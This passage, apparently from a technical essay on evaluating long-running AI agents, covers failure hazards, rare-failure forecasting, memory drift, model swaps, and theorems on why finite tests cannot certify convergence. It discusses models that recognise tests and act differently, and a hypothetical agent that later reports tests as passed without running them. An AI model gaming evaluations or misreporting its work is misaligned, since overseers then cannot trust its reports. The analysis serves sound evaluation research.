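Zhao applied this method to two public releases of METR's data. No model's 95% interval for k lay entirely below 1 in any of the main analyses, so the evidence for a falling hazard disappeared. In the older release, the intervals for all five of the strongest models lay entirely above 1, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. In the newer release, five strong models had enough data for this comparison, and three of them had intervals entirely above 1. But when Zhao compared all pairs of runs and included only tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten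 strong models had an interval entirely above 1.

These results are weak evidence that agents become more likely to fail as they go on. An agent that solves some tasks every time and others never would have an extremely high k, because two runs would both succeed as often as a single run does. GPT-5's results partly fit this pattern, and the simplest explanation is that it lacks the skills for some tasks. Zhao acknowledges that a high k could also mean that a task's difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time it takes a human. Telling these explanations apart would require running the same task repeatedly at several lengths.

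Even a correct k would be hard to apply to a deployment of 100,000 steps. METR warns that a time horizon is not how long an agent can work by itself, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's tasks also come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and Khanal and colleagues found that performance fell much more as software tasks got longer than as document tasks did.

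### METR's measurements in late 2026

The newest agents are becoming too capable for METR's tasks. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that its enlarged task suite contained relatively few tasks the latest models could not do. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

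METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) on 20 November. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should make the 50% horizon easier to measure, but they do little to help measure the 99% horizon. METR does not report the 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

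Human time is an uncertain measure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47% but hardly changes how fast they double. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely increases from two-minute to 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily, which is hard to reconcile with a constant risk per human minute.

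### Failures counted step by step

An evaluator can avoid the problems with human time by recording the step at which each run fails. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) did this for 84,540 runs of up to 20 steps with eight models. The task imitated the marshmallow test, a psychological experiment on self-control. At each step, the agent could take one marshmallow and end the run, or keep waiting to receive two at the end. The study counted taking the marshmallow early as failure. It estimated the survival curve with the *Kaplan–Meier* method, which multiplies together the shares of remaining runs that got through each step.

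About 6.2% of the agents gave in at the first step, and 17.6% gave in over all 20 steps. The average hazard over the remaining 19 steps was therefore only about 0.7% per step. An evaluator who assumed that the first-step hazard would continue would have expected 28% of agents to last all 20 steps, but 82% did.

No single shape of hazard fits all eight models, even on one simple task. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a nearly constant hazard, while for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite most of the risk came early. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a second period of higher risk late in the run, which a ten-step test would probably have missed.

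Some of the early failures may reflect the mix of personas that Bogdanov and colleagues gave the agents. The odds of giving in at any step were 8.65 times as high for a child persona as for an adult one. The most susceptible agents would tend to give in first, which lowers the average hazard among those remaining even if no agent becomes more patient. The models were also small or old. They could see the step number, so late failures may have been due more to the countdown than to the length of the run.

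### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

The rule of three uses only whether each trial failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from a clean test by measuring how close each query came to producing a failure. A query's *elicitation probability*, p, is the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They forecast the highest p among n deployment queries in three steps:

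1. Estimate p for each test query and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ: ln Pr(score > ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
3. Set that share to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert the result back into a probability.

The straight line comes from *extreme-value theory*, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the top of a distribution approaches one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form, which gives a straight line.

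Suppose a is −4. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then divides −ln p by 10^(1/4), or about 1.78. If the worst of 100 queries has a p of one in a million, the worst of 1,000 will have a p of about one in 2,400, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 12. A test that sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly find no failures, but a deployment of 100,000 queries would include a query that fails about once in 12 attempts.

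Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests to Claude models for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability of failure on the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the correct probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were badly wrong.

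They also forecast how often system prompts would lead a model to choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. A model's answers to such questions may not match what it would do as an agent.

The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that the test is large enough for its ten highest scores to follow the straight line. It extrapolates to more queries, not to longer runs. An evaluator could apply it to agents by treating each starting state as a query, estimating the chance of failure within 200 steps from each of 1,000 states, and forecasting the highest chance among 100,000 states. That forecast would still cover only the first 200 steps of each run, so it would not show how likely the agent is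 to fail at step 5,000.

It would also take a lot of computation. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of a particular answer directly from the model. An evaluator can't do that for a failure that can happen in many ways over 200 steps, and would have to repeat the run many times from every state. A hundred repeats from one state without a failure would only show that the failure probability from that state is below about 3%.

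### Software that must almost never fail

The same arithmetic applies to certifying aircraft software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than about one in a billion. At that rate, a single system would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

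They also examined a popular way around the problem, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote on each output. If the versions failed independently, an engineer could multiply their failure probabilities and get a tiny number. But versions written by different teams can share mistakes, and showing that they fail independently would take about as much testing as measuring the whole system. Multiplying an agent's failure rate by the rate at which its monitor misses failures has the same problem, because a situation that makes the agent fail may also make the monitor miss the failure.

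Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the question through Bayesian statistics. Suppose the failure rate r is constant, and the evaluator initially considers every rate equally plausible. After N clean steps, the chance that the next D steps are also clean is

∫ e^(−r(N + D)) dr / ∫ e^(−rN) dr = N / (N + D)

A clean test therefore gives only an even chance of a clean deployment of the same length. After 200,000 clean steps, the chance of a clean 100,000-step deployment is two-thirds. The 33% risk of failure is lower than the 78% from the rule of three because it averages over the possible failure rates, while the rule of three uses the highest plausible one. Reaching a 95% chance of a clean deployment would take 1.9 million clean steps, or 19 times the deployment length.

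Strong prior evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed. If experience with similar agents counts as M steps without a failure, the evaluator can replace N with N + M in the formula. With 200,000 steps of testing, M would have to be 1.7 million to reach 95%, so most of the evidence would come from the other agents. Relying on them is reasonable only if the new agent is likely to fail in the same ways and at similar rates.

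Evidence that a failure is impossible can help more. Suppose an engineer has removed the agent's permission to delete the database, and the evaluator is 90% sure that the change worked. Before any testing, the chance of a deletion during deployment could be as high as 10%. If the agent would otherwise delete the database at some constant rate, then 200,000 steps without a deletion reduce that chance to at most 1.6%, whatever the rate is. But if those steps came from 200-step runs and the risk might begin only after step 200, the limit stays at 10%.

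## When the deployed process differs from the tested one

Nearly all the calculations so far assume that the deployed agent is the same process the evaluator tested. But the customer may get a different process, because memory can change how an agent responds to the same situation, a developer can replace the model or a tool during deployment, and an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

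### Agents whose rules depend on their history

An agent whose memory only grows has no stationary distribution, but its behaviour might still settle. To describe this, let x be the agent's situation excluding its memory, and let the memory determine which transition rule applies to x.

Statisticians have a theory of such processes because many samplers tune themselves. In *adaptive MCMC*, the program adjusts its own rule based on the states it has visited, for example by proposing larger moves. *Individual adaptation* (2014) explains that this violates the Markov condition, so the standard convergence theorems do not apply, and that even simple, reasonable-looking adaptive algorithms may fail to converge.

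The two-mode agent illustrates this. Suppose it can follow either of two rules. Its chance of switching modes at each step is 1/10,000 under the fast rule and 1/100,000 under the slow rule, whichever mode it is in. If it always follows the same rule, it spends half its time in each mode. Now suppose the agent writes a note whenever it changes mode, and the latest note determines which rule it follows.

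| Rule in the good mode | Rule in the bad mode | Long-run share of bad steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | 50% |
| Slow | Slow | 50% |
| Fast | Slow | 91% |
| Slow | Fast | 9% |

The third row is the original two-mode agent. An evaluator could freeze the memory, measure each rule perfectly and get 50% both times, yet still be wrong about the agent that alternates between the two rules.

### Two conditions for convergence

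Roberts and Rosenthal proved in 2007 that two conditions are enough to prevent this, provided that every rule, if held fixed, converges to the same distribution π. *Adaptive Incremental Mixture Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2016) states both conditions. Let Pₜ be the rule used at step t and Xₜ the situation at that step.

*Diminishing adaptation* requires the changes in the rule to die away:

Dₜ = max over x of ‖Pₜ₊₁(x, ·) − Pₜ(x, ·)‖ → 0 in probability

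This means that the chance of a change above any given size falls to zero. Large changes are acceptable if they become rare enough.

*Containment* requires that the current rule never becomes too slow. Let Mₜ(ε) be the number of steps the process would need to get within ε of π if the rule stopped changing at step t. Mₜ(ε) must stay bounded in probability, which means that for any small chance δ, there is a fixed limit that Mₜ(ε) stays within at each step t with probability at least 1 − δ.

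The agent in the third row meets containment because its two rules have mixing times of about 3,500 and 35,000 steps. It fails diminishing adaptation because its rule changes, though each has a size of only 0.00009, never become smaller or rarer.

The opposite failure is also possible. Suppose an agent becomes more set in its ways, so that its chance of switching mode at step t is 1/(t + 1)². The changes in its rule shrink to zero, and each rule on its own would still divide the time equally. But the chance that the agent never leaves the mode it started in is

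(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16) … = 1/2

Its rules slow down without limit, so containment fails and the starting mode matters for ever.

A proof in *Adaptive Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Auxiliary Variable Method* (2012) shows why the two conditions together are enough. Under containment, the current rule would bring the process within ε of π in some number of steps, N. Under diminishing adaptation, the rule hardly changes over N steps once the run is late enough. At that point, the process and a copy whose rule stopped changing N steps ago end up in different states with probability at most 2ε. The copy is within ε of π, so the process is within 3ε.

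The theorem describes an endless run, and N can be longer than a whole deployment. With ε = 0.01, the slow rule needs about 196,000 steps, nearly twice the 100,000-step deployment. The argument applies only if the agent's memory leaves its behaviour almost unchanged for that long.

### Whether an agent's memory can meet them

The requirement of a shared π is already a problem for agents. Designers of adaptive samplers give every rule the same target, but nobody does this for an agent's memories. A note such as "skip the slow tests" may change both how quickly the agent settles and how often it misbehaves in the long run.

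Diminishing adaptation is not guaranteed in an agent with a growing memory. Each new note is a smaller share of the whole, but its effect need not be proportional to its share. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents used their tools worse with biased memories than with neutral ones in every model tested, and that a small fraction of the biased memories could produce nearly the full effect. A developer can enforce diminishing adaptation by freezing the memory after a certain step or by making updates steadily rarer, but the agent then learns less.

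Containment is easier to meet if the memory has a maximum size. Only finitely many memories are then possible, so containment holds if the rule for each one converges to π. The bound could still be astronomically large, as it was for the chain of full context windows. Without a maximum size, an agent could keep recording the same habit until it almost never tried anything else. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes *procedural drift*, in which an agent might learn a convoluted workaround for a simple request to another program and keep it in memory.

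Even for samplers, containment usually needs a separate proof for each algorithm. *Ergodicity of an Adaptive MCMC Sampler under a Probability Bound* (2026) tries to make both conditions easier to verify, but only for samplers with a known target. Someone evaluating an agent can at best find evidence that diminishing adaptation fails. They could repeat the test for slow degradation with copies saved every 10,000 steps and check whether the differences in behaviour shrink. If they don't, the agent is still changing, but even if they do, it may still be changing on tasks outside the test, because Dₜ is a maximum over every situation.

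An agent that fails the conditions may still settle. *The Containment Condition and AdapFail algorithms* (2013) shows that containment is not necessary for convergence. For example, a process that alternates between a rule that does nothing and one that mixes well converges at half the speed of the second rule alone, even though the first rule would never converge by itself.

### Memories that agents rewrite repeatedly

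Many agents summarise their memory as they work, and each summary replaces the one before it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls the result *summarization drift*. After enough passes, the summary becomes a generic version of events that lacks the unusual details. In the paper's example, an agent calls a production database after at least three rounds of summarising.

A short test may end before the agent rewrites its memory even once. Suppose an agent summarises its memory every 500 steps, and each summary has a 1% chance of dropping the instruction never to touch the production database. A 200-step test ends before the first summary, but a 100,000-step deployment includes 200 summaries. The probability that the instruction survives all of them is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

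Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, measured the damage from repeatedly rewriting a model's memory. They had GPT-5.4 write lessons from correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles it had already solved without memory. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy on those puzzles fell from 100% to 53% by the tenth round. When it wrote lessons from all the solutions in a single update, accuracy stayed at 100% after 50 rounds. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the repeated small updates must have caused the drop.

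They also made ten runs on a wider set of 33 puzzles. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after ten. Choosing puzzles that the model could solve without memory inflates the 58.5% figure, but it can't explain the drop from the first pass to the tenth.

Zhang and colleagues then let coding agents inspect, revise and delete their own memories over 400 steps. The table gives accuracy on the puzzles.

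| Model | No memory | Peak | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

An evaluator who stopped at the peak would have concluded that memory helped every model. By step 400, only Claude Sonnet 5 still scored higher with memory than without it. Some of the decline is probably noise, because the peak is the highest of several uncertain measurements. All the scores are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 test puzzles. The standard error would then be up to seven percentage points, so noise is less likely to explain the two drops of 22 points.

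Keeping the raw records avoids the rewriting. Agents that could choose what to keep mostly preserved raw records, and they were about twice as accurate as agents that had to summarise. But raw records grow without limit, so developers will eventually have to compress them.

To test for this kind of drift, an evaluator could put a memory through 200 rewrites, adding typical new material each time, and check whether the important instructions survive. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* suggests keeping a permanent record of raw observations as an approximation to the truth, and the evaluator could compare each rewritten memory with that record. This takes much less computation than running the agent for 100,000 steps, although it would miss errors that arise only from the agent's own mistakes.

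### Replaced models and tools

A new model changes the transition matrix at once, and this can happen mid-deployment. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports a six-week half-life for AI models in use, based on data from Vercel, a cloud platform for web applications. If this means that a team has an even chance of switching models within six weeks, and switches at a constant rate, the chance of a switch during a deployment of twelve or thirteen days is about 19%. The data come from only one company's customers. A team can avoid the problem by keeping the same model until the deployment ends.

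Evidence about older models can go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They repeated each study's set-up, fitted a trend in effect size by model release date, and compared the fitted value for September 2026 with the original effect size.

| Verdict | Findings | Typical examples |
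|---|---|---|
| Expired: a fifth of the original effect or less | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, inventing citations, abandoning correct answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Susceptibility to jailbreaks and prompt injection, invented software package names |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Models favouring their own work when they act as judges |

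Most of the findings had expired or weakened substantially within 15 months of publication. The verdicts don't mean that 44% of safety evaluations become wrong in that time. Many of the findings describe faults that developers wanted to fix, so their disappearance is often an improvement. Widely cited findings may also start with unusually large effects, some of which would shrink in any repeat of the study. Because each verdict rests on a trend across models, an expired effect can still be strong in the model a team uses.

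An evaluator therefore can't treat 15 months as an expiry date. A result about one version of a model remains true of that version, but it may stop describing the deployed agent on the day of an update. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) similarly distinguishes a study's findings about a particular system from a present-tense claim about "large language models". One of the 40 records it audited was accepted only three days before publication, yet its newest model was already about 287 days old. The paper recommends identifying the tested system, dating the claim and recording later changes. For an agent, that record should cover the model, the tools, the instructions and the software that manages the memory.

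Tests of an old model may still provide some evidence about its replacement. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 1.9 million test steps without a failure give a 95% chance of completing a 100,000-step deployment without one. If the developer then replaces the model, and the evaluator counts each old step as a tenth of a step with the new one, the chance falls to 190,000/290,000, or about 66%. The one-tenth weight is a guess, and only new tests could show whether it is reasonable.

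The new model also inherits a memory it did not write. Zhang and colleagues built a memory with GPT-5.4 and then had the much smaller GPT-5-nano continue updating it. The memory became less useful to all three models that used it, sometimes abruptly from one check to the next. Testing the new model with an empty memory would not reveal this problem, so the evaluator should start some runs from copies of memories in current use.

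Users also worry that developers quietly change a model without changing its name. NinjaHawk (2026) checked for this in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* by asking Claude Opus 5.5 the same 78 questions every day, chosen because the model sometimes answered them correctly. Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the last ten. The final change was −1.5 percentage points with a standard error of 1.8, so the data are consistent both with no change and with a fall of about five points. A daily check like this can catch a large change in the model's answers but would almost certainly miss a new tendency that appears once in 10,000 steps.

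### Agents that recognise tests

Even with a fixed model and no memory, an agent may act on clues that it is being tested, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses measurements from the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript of an automated behavioural audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

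These percentages don't show how much the choices changed, or whether they became better or worse. The post criticises Anthropic for providing little or no estimate of either.

Other studies also show that models can distinguish tests from ordinary use, but how well they appear to do so depends on the method. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that frontier models can often recognise evaluations. However, the choice of model used to produce the "real" comparison conversations accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the measurements and could change which model ranked highest. Prompts that helped one model recognise evaluations well could leave another doing little better than chance. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied a simple classifier to the internal activity of six models. The classifier separated test prompts from deployment prompts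 in all six, scoring above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5. It might partly have detected differences in wording, so this doesn't prove that the models acted on the distinction.

Evidence about behaviour is mixed:

- *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did.
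- According to *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), Sheshadri and colleagues looked for models that comply more when they think someone is observing them, and found a gap above 1% in only five of 25 models.
- *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes research in which explicit reasoning about being in a test could reduce covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them.

The effect therefore seems to be small in many models and settings, but the third result concerns the kind of behaviour safety evaluators most want to measure. At least one outside evaluator has declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

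### Why more test runs do not remove the bias

Suppose an agent fails in a share r_real of runs that it takes for real work and a share r_test of runs that it takes for tests. If it recognises a share w of the evaluator's runs, and recognition is unrelated to how risky the task is, then the measured failure rate approaches

w · r_test + (1 − w) · r_real

as the number of runs grows. If the agent takes all its deployment for real work, its failure rate there is r_real. The expected squared error of the evaluator's estimate is then

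w² (r_real − r_test)² + variance

More runs reduce the variance, but they leave the first term unchanged.

Suppose an agent fails in 2% of the runs it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 43% of test runs as tests, the measured failure rate approaches 1.14% as runs are added. With 1,000 runs, the standard error is about 0.34 percentage points, so the evaluator would at least know that the estimate is imprecise. With 100,000 runs, the standard error falls to about 0.03 points, and the 95% interval of roughly 1.07% to 1.21% would look precise while excluding the true rate of 2%.

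If the agent recognises every test, all the runs will be clean. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.3% after 1,000 runs and 0.03% after 10,000, while the failure rate in deployment remains 2%. R-hat won't help either, because every run has the same bias and so the runs agree. (An agent that changes only at a step beyond every test would pass in the same way without recognising anything.)

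Discarding the runs that the agent recognised as tests would remove the bias if the evaluator could identify them all, but an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it. The runs it does not recognise may also involve different kinds of task from the rest. Discarding runs would also reduce the evidence. With 43% of 1,000 clean runs removed, the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 0.5%.

Extra runs would be better used to vary the clues that the agent is being tested. The evaluator could give the agent the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test, such as placeholder names or an empty inbox, and compare the failure rates. A difference would show that these clues affect the failure rate, but finding no difference would be weaker evidence that clues don't matter, because both versions might contain a clue the evaluator overlooked.

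Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity, which made it behave during a test as it did with real users. They could check that the method worked because they knew how they had trained the model to behave in each setting. An evaluator who adjusts an ordinary agent and sees no change can't tell whether the agent behaves the same way in both settings or the adjustment failed.

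## Guarantees that no finite evaluation can give

The simplest failure that no evaluation can detect is one that begins after the last step of every test. Suppose agent A does its job at every step. Agent B follows the same rule as A for its first 200 steps, and from step 201 it reports tests as passed without running them. In 200-step runs, A and B produce every possible log with the same probability, however many runs there are. The evaluator's decision depends only on the logs, perhaps with some coin flips added, so

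Pr(pass | B) = Pr(pass | A)

This is true of any rule applied to the logs, including rules that nobody has invented yet. A rule that approves A 95% of the time also approves B 95% of the time, and it can't usually reject B without usually rejecting A. The same problem affects estimates of an agent's share of bad steps. Over 100,000 steps, that share is 0% for A and 99.8% for B, so any single number the evaluator reports is wrong by at least 49.9 percentage points for one of them.

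*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this argument for language models. It assumes that some possible models behave the same way on every interaction in the evaluation but differently elsewhere. This is plausible for such large systems because many different models fit any finite set of observations. But the argument shows only that an agent like B is possible, not that a developer is likely to produce one. An evaluator with another reason to rule out B can still rely on the test.

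Several theorems extend the argument to cases where the tester knows more, or where the difference might show up during the test.

### Chains with infinitely many states

In *Stationarity Detection in the Initial Transient Problem*, Asmussen, Glynn and Thorisson (1992) asked whether a program can detect from a simulated run when a Markov chain has settled. The program receives every state the chain visits, can use extra random numbers, and can run for any length of time, provided that it eventually stops. It must then output a state drawn from the stationary distribution π. It isn't given the transition probabilities, and it must work for every chain in some class.

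No such program exists if the class contains every chain that has a countably infinite set of states (one that can be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on) and converges to a stationary distribution. Approximation is also impossible. For any number below 1, no program can produce output whose distribution is within that total variation distance of π for every chain in the class. This rules out even a guarantee of 0.99, which would be almost uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds 1.

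The proof changes the chain only where the program has not looked:

1. Run the program on some ordinary chain. Because it eventually stops, there is a number A such that, with probability at least 99.5%, the program sees only states 0 to A and outputs one of them.
2. Change the chain only in the states above A. In each of these, let it stay where it is with probability a, and otherwise move as before.
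3. The program can't notice the change without going above A. On the new chain, it therefore still outputs a state between 0 and A with probability at least 99.5%.
4. Move a towards 1. Visits to the states above A become so long that the new chain eventually spends more than 99.5% of its time there.

The program now gives a combined probability of at least 99.5% to states whose combined long-run probability is below 0.5%, so the distance between its output and π is at least 0.99.

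The two-mode agent has the same problem, because clean runs contain no information about its recovery probability q. The theorem also applies to agents that have infinitely many possible memories and sometimes clear them, unless the evaluator knows something more. Asmussen and colleagues attribute the problem to not knowing how long the chain might take to return to a given state. They have an exact method for processes that always restart within a known maximum time.

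### A known number of states

An exact method also exists for any chain with a known, finite number of states, provided that every state can eventually reach every other. The method outputs each state with exactly its probability under π, even though π can't be calculated exactly from a finite run.

For the two-mode agent, Asmussen and colleagues' method times one visit to the good mode and one to the bad mode, and outputs whichever mode lasted longer. To prevent ties, it counts each step as a random length of time, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The two visits then last for exponential times with rates p and q, so

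Pr(the bad visit lasts longer) = p/(p + q) = 10/11

This is exactly the long-run share of bad steps. The two visits take 110,000 steps on average, longer than the whole deployment, and give the evaluator only one draw, either "good" or "bad". Estimating the long-run share to within ten percentage points would take about 32 draws, or 3.5 million steps.

With more states, the method combines them in larger and larger groups, and the expected number of steps rises steeply. For a chain that moves left or right along a line of states with equal probability, that number is about 150,000 for 32 states and 1.7 × 10¹⁷ for 1,024.

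Lovász and Winkler (1995), in *Exact Mixing in an Unknown Markov Chain*, found a simpler rule. For two modes, it flips a coin, then waits until the agent is in the good mode if the coin lands heads, or the bad mode if it lands tails. If the mode changes at the next step, the rule stops and outputs the new mode. Otherwise, it flips again. The chance of stopping in the bad mode is proportional to p and the chance of stopping in the good mode to q, as required. If the rule keeps failing to stop, it starts to look more than one step ahead.

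For a chain with n states, the rule takes fewer than 6n²h² steps on average, where h is the longest average time the chain takes to get from one state to another. For the two-mode agent, h is 100,000, so the average is below 240 billion steps, although the rule may finish much sooner. Lovász and Winkler report that Propp and Wilson later devised a faster rule, which takes at most a constant multiple of the time the chain needs to visit every state.

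No rule can do much better than that, because Lovász and Winkler prove that a valid rule never stops before every state has been visited. If a rule could stop with state j unvisited, we could make j much harder to leave without changing the probability of the observed run, which never reached j. The chain would then spend almost all its time in j, so the rule would stop in some other state far more often than it should.

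The evaluator must also get the number of modes right. If they say there are two, a valid rule won't stop until the bad mode appears, which takes 10,000 steps on average if the agent starts in the good mode. If they don't know about the bad mode and say there is only one, the rule can stop immediately. If they list a third mode that the agent can never enter, the rule will never stop.

### Reading the program

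The evaluator might avoid this waiting by studying how the agent works. Bhatnagar and colleagues give the tester the chain's complete rule, as a small program that takes the current state and some random bits and returns the next state. They also give the tester a correct upper limit on the mixing time. The tester only has to distinguish a chain that is clearly within 1/4 of its stationary distribution by step t from one that is still clearly further away than that after several times as many steps.

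They prove that this is still hard, in the sense that a fast method for every chain would also give a fast method for every problem in some large class. The class depends on the version of the question.

| Question | Difficulty | What the class contains |
|---|---|---|
| Has the chain converged from one given start? | SZK-hard | SZK: problems whose answer someone can prove to a checker while revealing almost nothing else |
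| Has it converged from every start? | coNP-hard | coNP: problems where one example can prove that the answer is no, such as "Is this logical formula always false?" |
| The same, with no limit on the mixing time | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE: problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes |

Computer scientists believe that none of these classes has fast methods for all its problems, but nobody has proved it.

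The proof for coNP builds a chain from a logical formula. Each state of the chain is a list of n true-or-false values, one for each variable in the formula. At each step, the chain either stays where it is or changes one value at random, with equal probability, except that it very rarely leaves a list that makes the formula true. The chain mixes in about n log n steps if no such list exists, but if one does, the chain mixes very slowly when it starts there. Anyone who could tell whether the chain mixes quickly from every start could therefore tell whether the formula can ever be true.

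With 100 values, there are about 10³⁰ possible lists, so a simulated run would practically never come across the one that matters. The program contains the formula, but finding that list requires solving the formula.

This theorem matters only to an evaluator who cares about every possible start, because the problematic one can be extremely rare. If only one list makes the formula true, and the chain leaves it with probability one in a million, that list has a long-run probability below 10⁻²⁴. The question about one given start is closer to what evaluators ask. For that question, the proof uses a chain whose convergence depends on whether two programs produce random outputs with similar distributions. Both results concern methods that must work for every chain, so a particular agent might still be easy to analyse. But they show that having an agent's code and weights isn't automatically enough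 to test convergence.

### Checking against a known target

In *MCMC Can See Can't See*, Matsui Smola (2026) considers a tester who knows the target distribution, as MCMC users do but evaluators do not. Each item on the tester's checklist compares one average, such as the mean score, under the chain's current distribution with the same average under the target. The theorem assumes that the tester knows both averages exactly, without sampling noise.

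Matsui Smola proves that no finite checklist of this kind can certify convergence. For any target distribution with a density and any m checks, some chain converges to the target and passes every check at every step, even though its distribution never equals the target.

The proof comes down to counting equations. Divide the possible states into m + 2 regions and move some probability between them. The m averages and the total probability must stay the same, which gives m + 1 linear equations in m + 2 unknowns. Such a system always has a solution other than leaving everything unchanged. With a single check on the mean score, three regions are enough:

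| Score | Long-run share of steps | Share at the time of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 80% |
| 1 | 30% | 10% |

The mean is 0.5 in both columns, but in the long run the agent will score zero three times as often. Checking the variance too would catch this case, but with four possible scores, another distribution would match both the mean and the variance.

To complete the proof, Matsui Smola starts a chain from the altered distribution. At each step, the chain draws a new state from the target with probability ρ and otherwise stays where it is. After t steps, the chain's distribution differs from the target by (1 − ρ)ᵗ times the original difference. Because only the size of the difference changes, the chain still passes every check.

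Nearly every chain differs slightly from its target at every finite step, and a tiny difference is harmless. But ρ can be arbitrarily small, so a large difference can persist through any number of steps without failing a check.

Running more chains doesn't solve the problem. The average squared error of several chains is the sum of two parts:

average squared error = (error the chains share)² + disagreement between the chains

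R-hat detects only disagreement between chains. Matsui Smola ran four chains of 20,000 steps on a target with two equal, well-separated peaks, starting them all at the same peak. In 30 repetitions, R-hat never exceeded 1.0023 and the effective sample size never fell below 4,858, although the chains had missed half the distribution. More complicated statistics don't help if they depend on finitely many averages, because a sampler that matches those averages will pass.

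A limit on the hidden error is possible if the tester knows how far the chain's starting distribution was from the target. Let R be the root-mean-square difference between 1 and the ratio of the starting density to the target density. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the target along its most variable directions, in a space of functions that the tester chooses. After the chain has passed the best m checks, the largest error that can remain is at most

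R · √λₘ₊₁

where the error is the largest difference in the average of any function of limited size in that space. If λⱼ falls in proportion to 1/j², doubling the number of checks roughly halves this limit.

The difficulty is finding R. For the two-mode agent, which always starts in the good mode, R² = π(bad)/π(good) = 10. To calculate R, the evaluator would already need to know the long-run share of bad steps. Matsui Smola notes that passing the checklist can't confirm this kind of assumption.

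The same paper proves that, late enough in a run, the quantities that change most slowly are close to the best ones to check. Testers can estimate these quantities from pilot runs, but two pilot runs that agree may have missed the same region.

### How R-hat can be wrong almost every time

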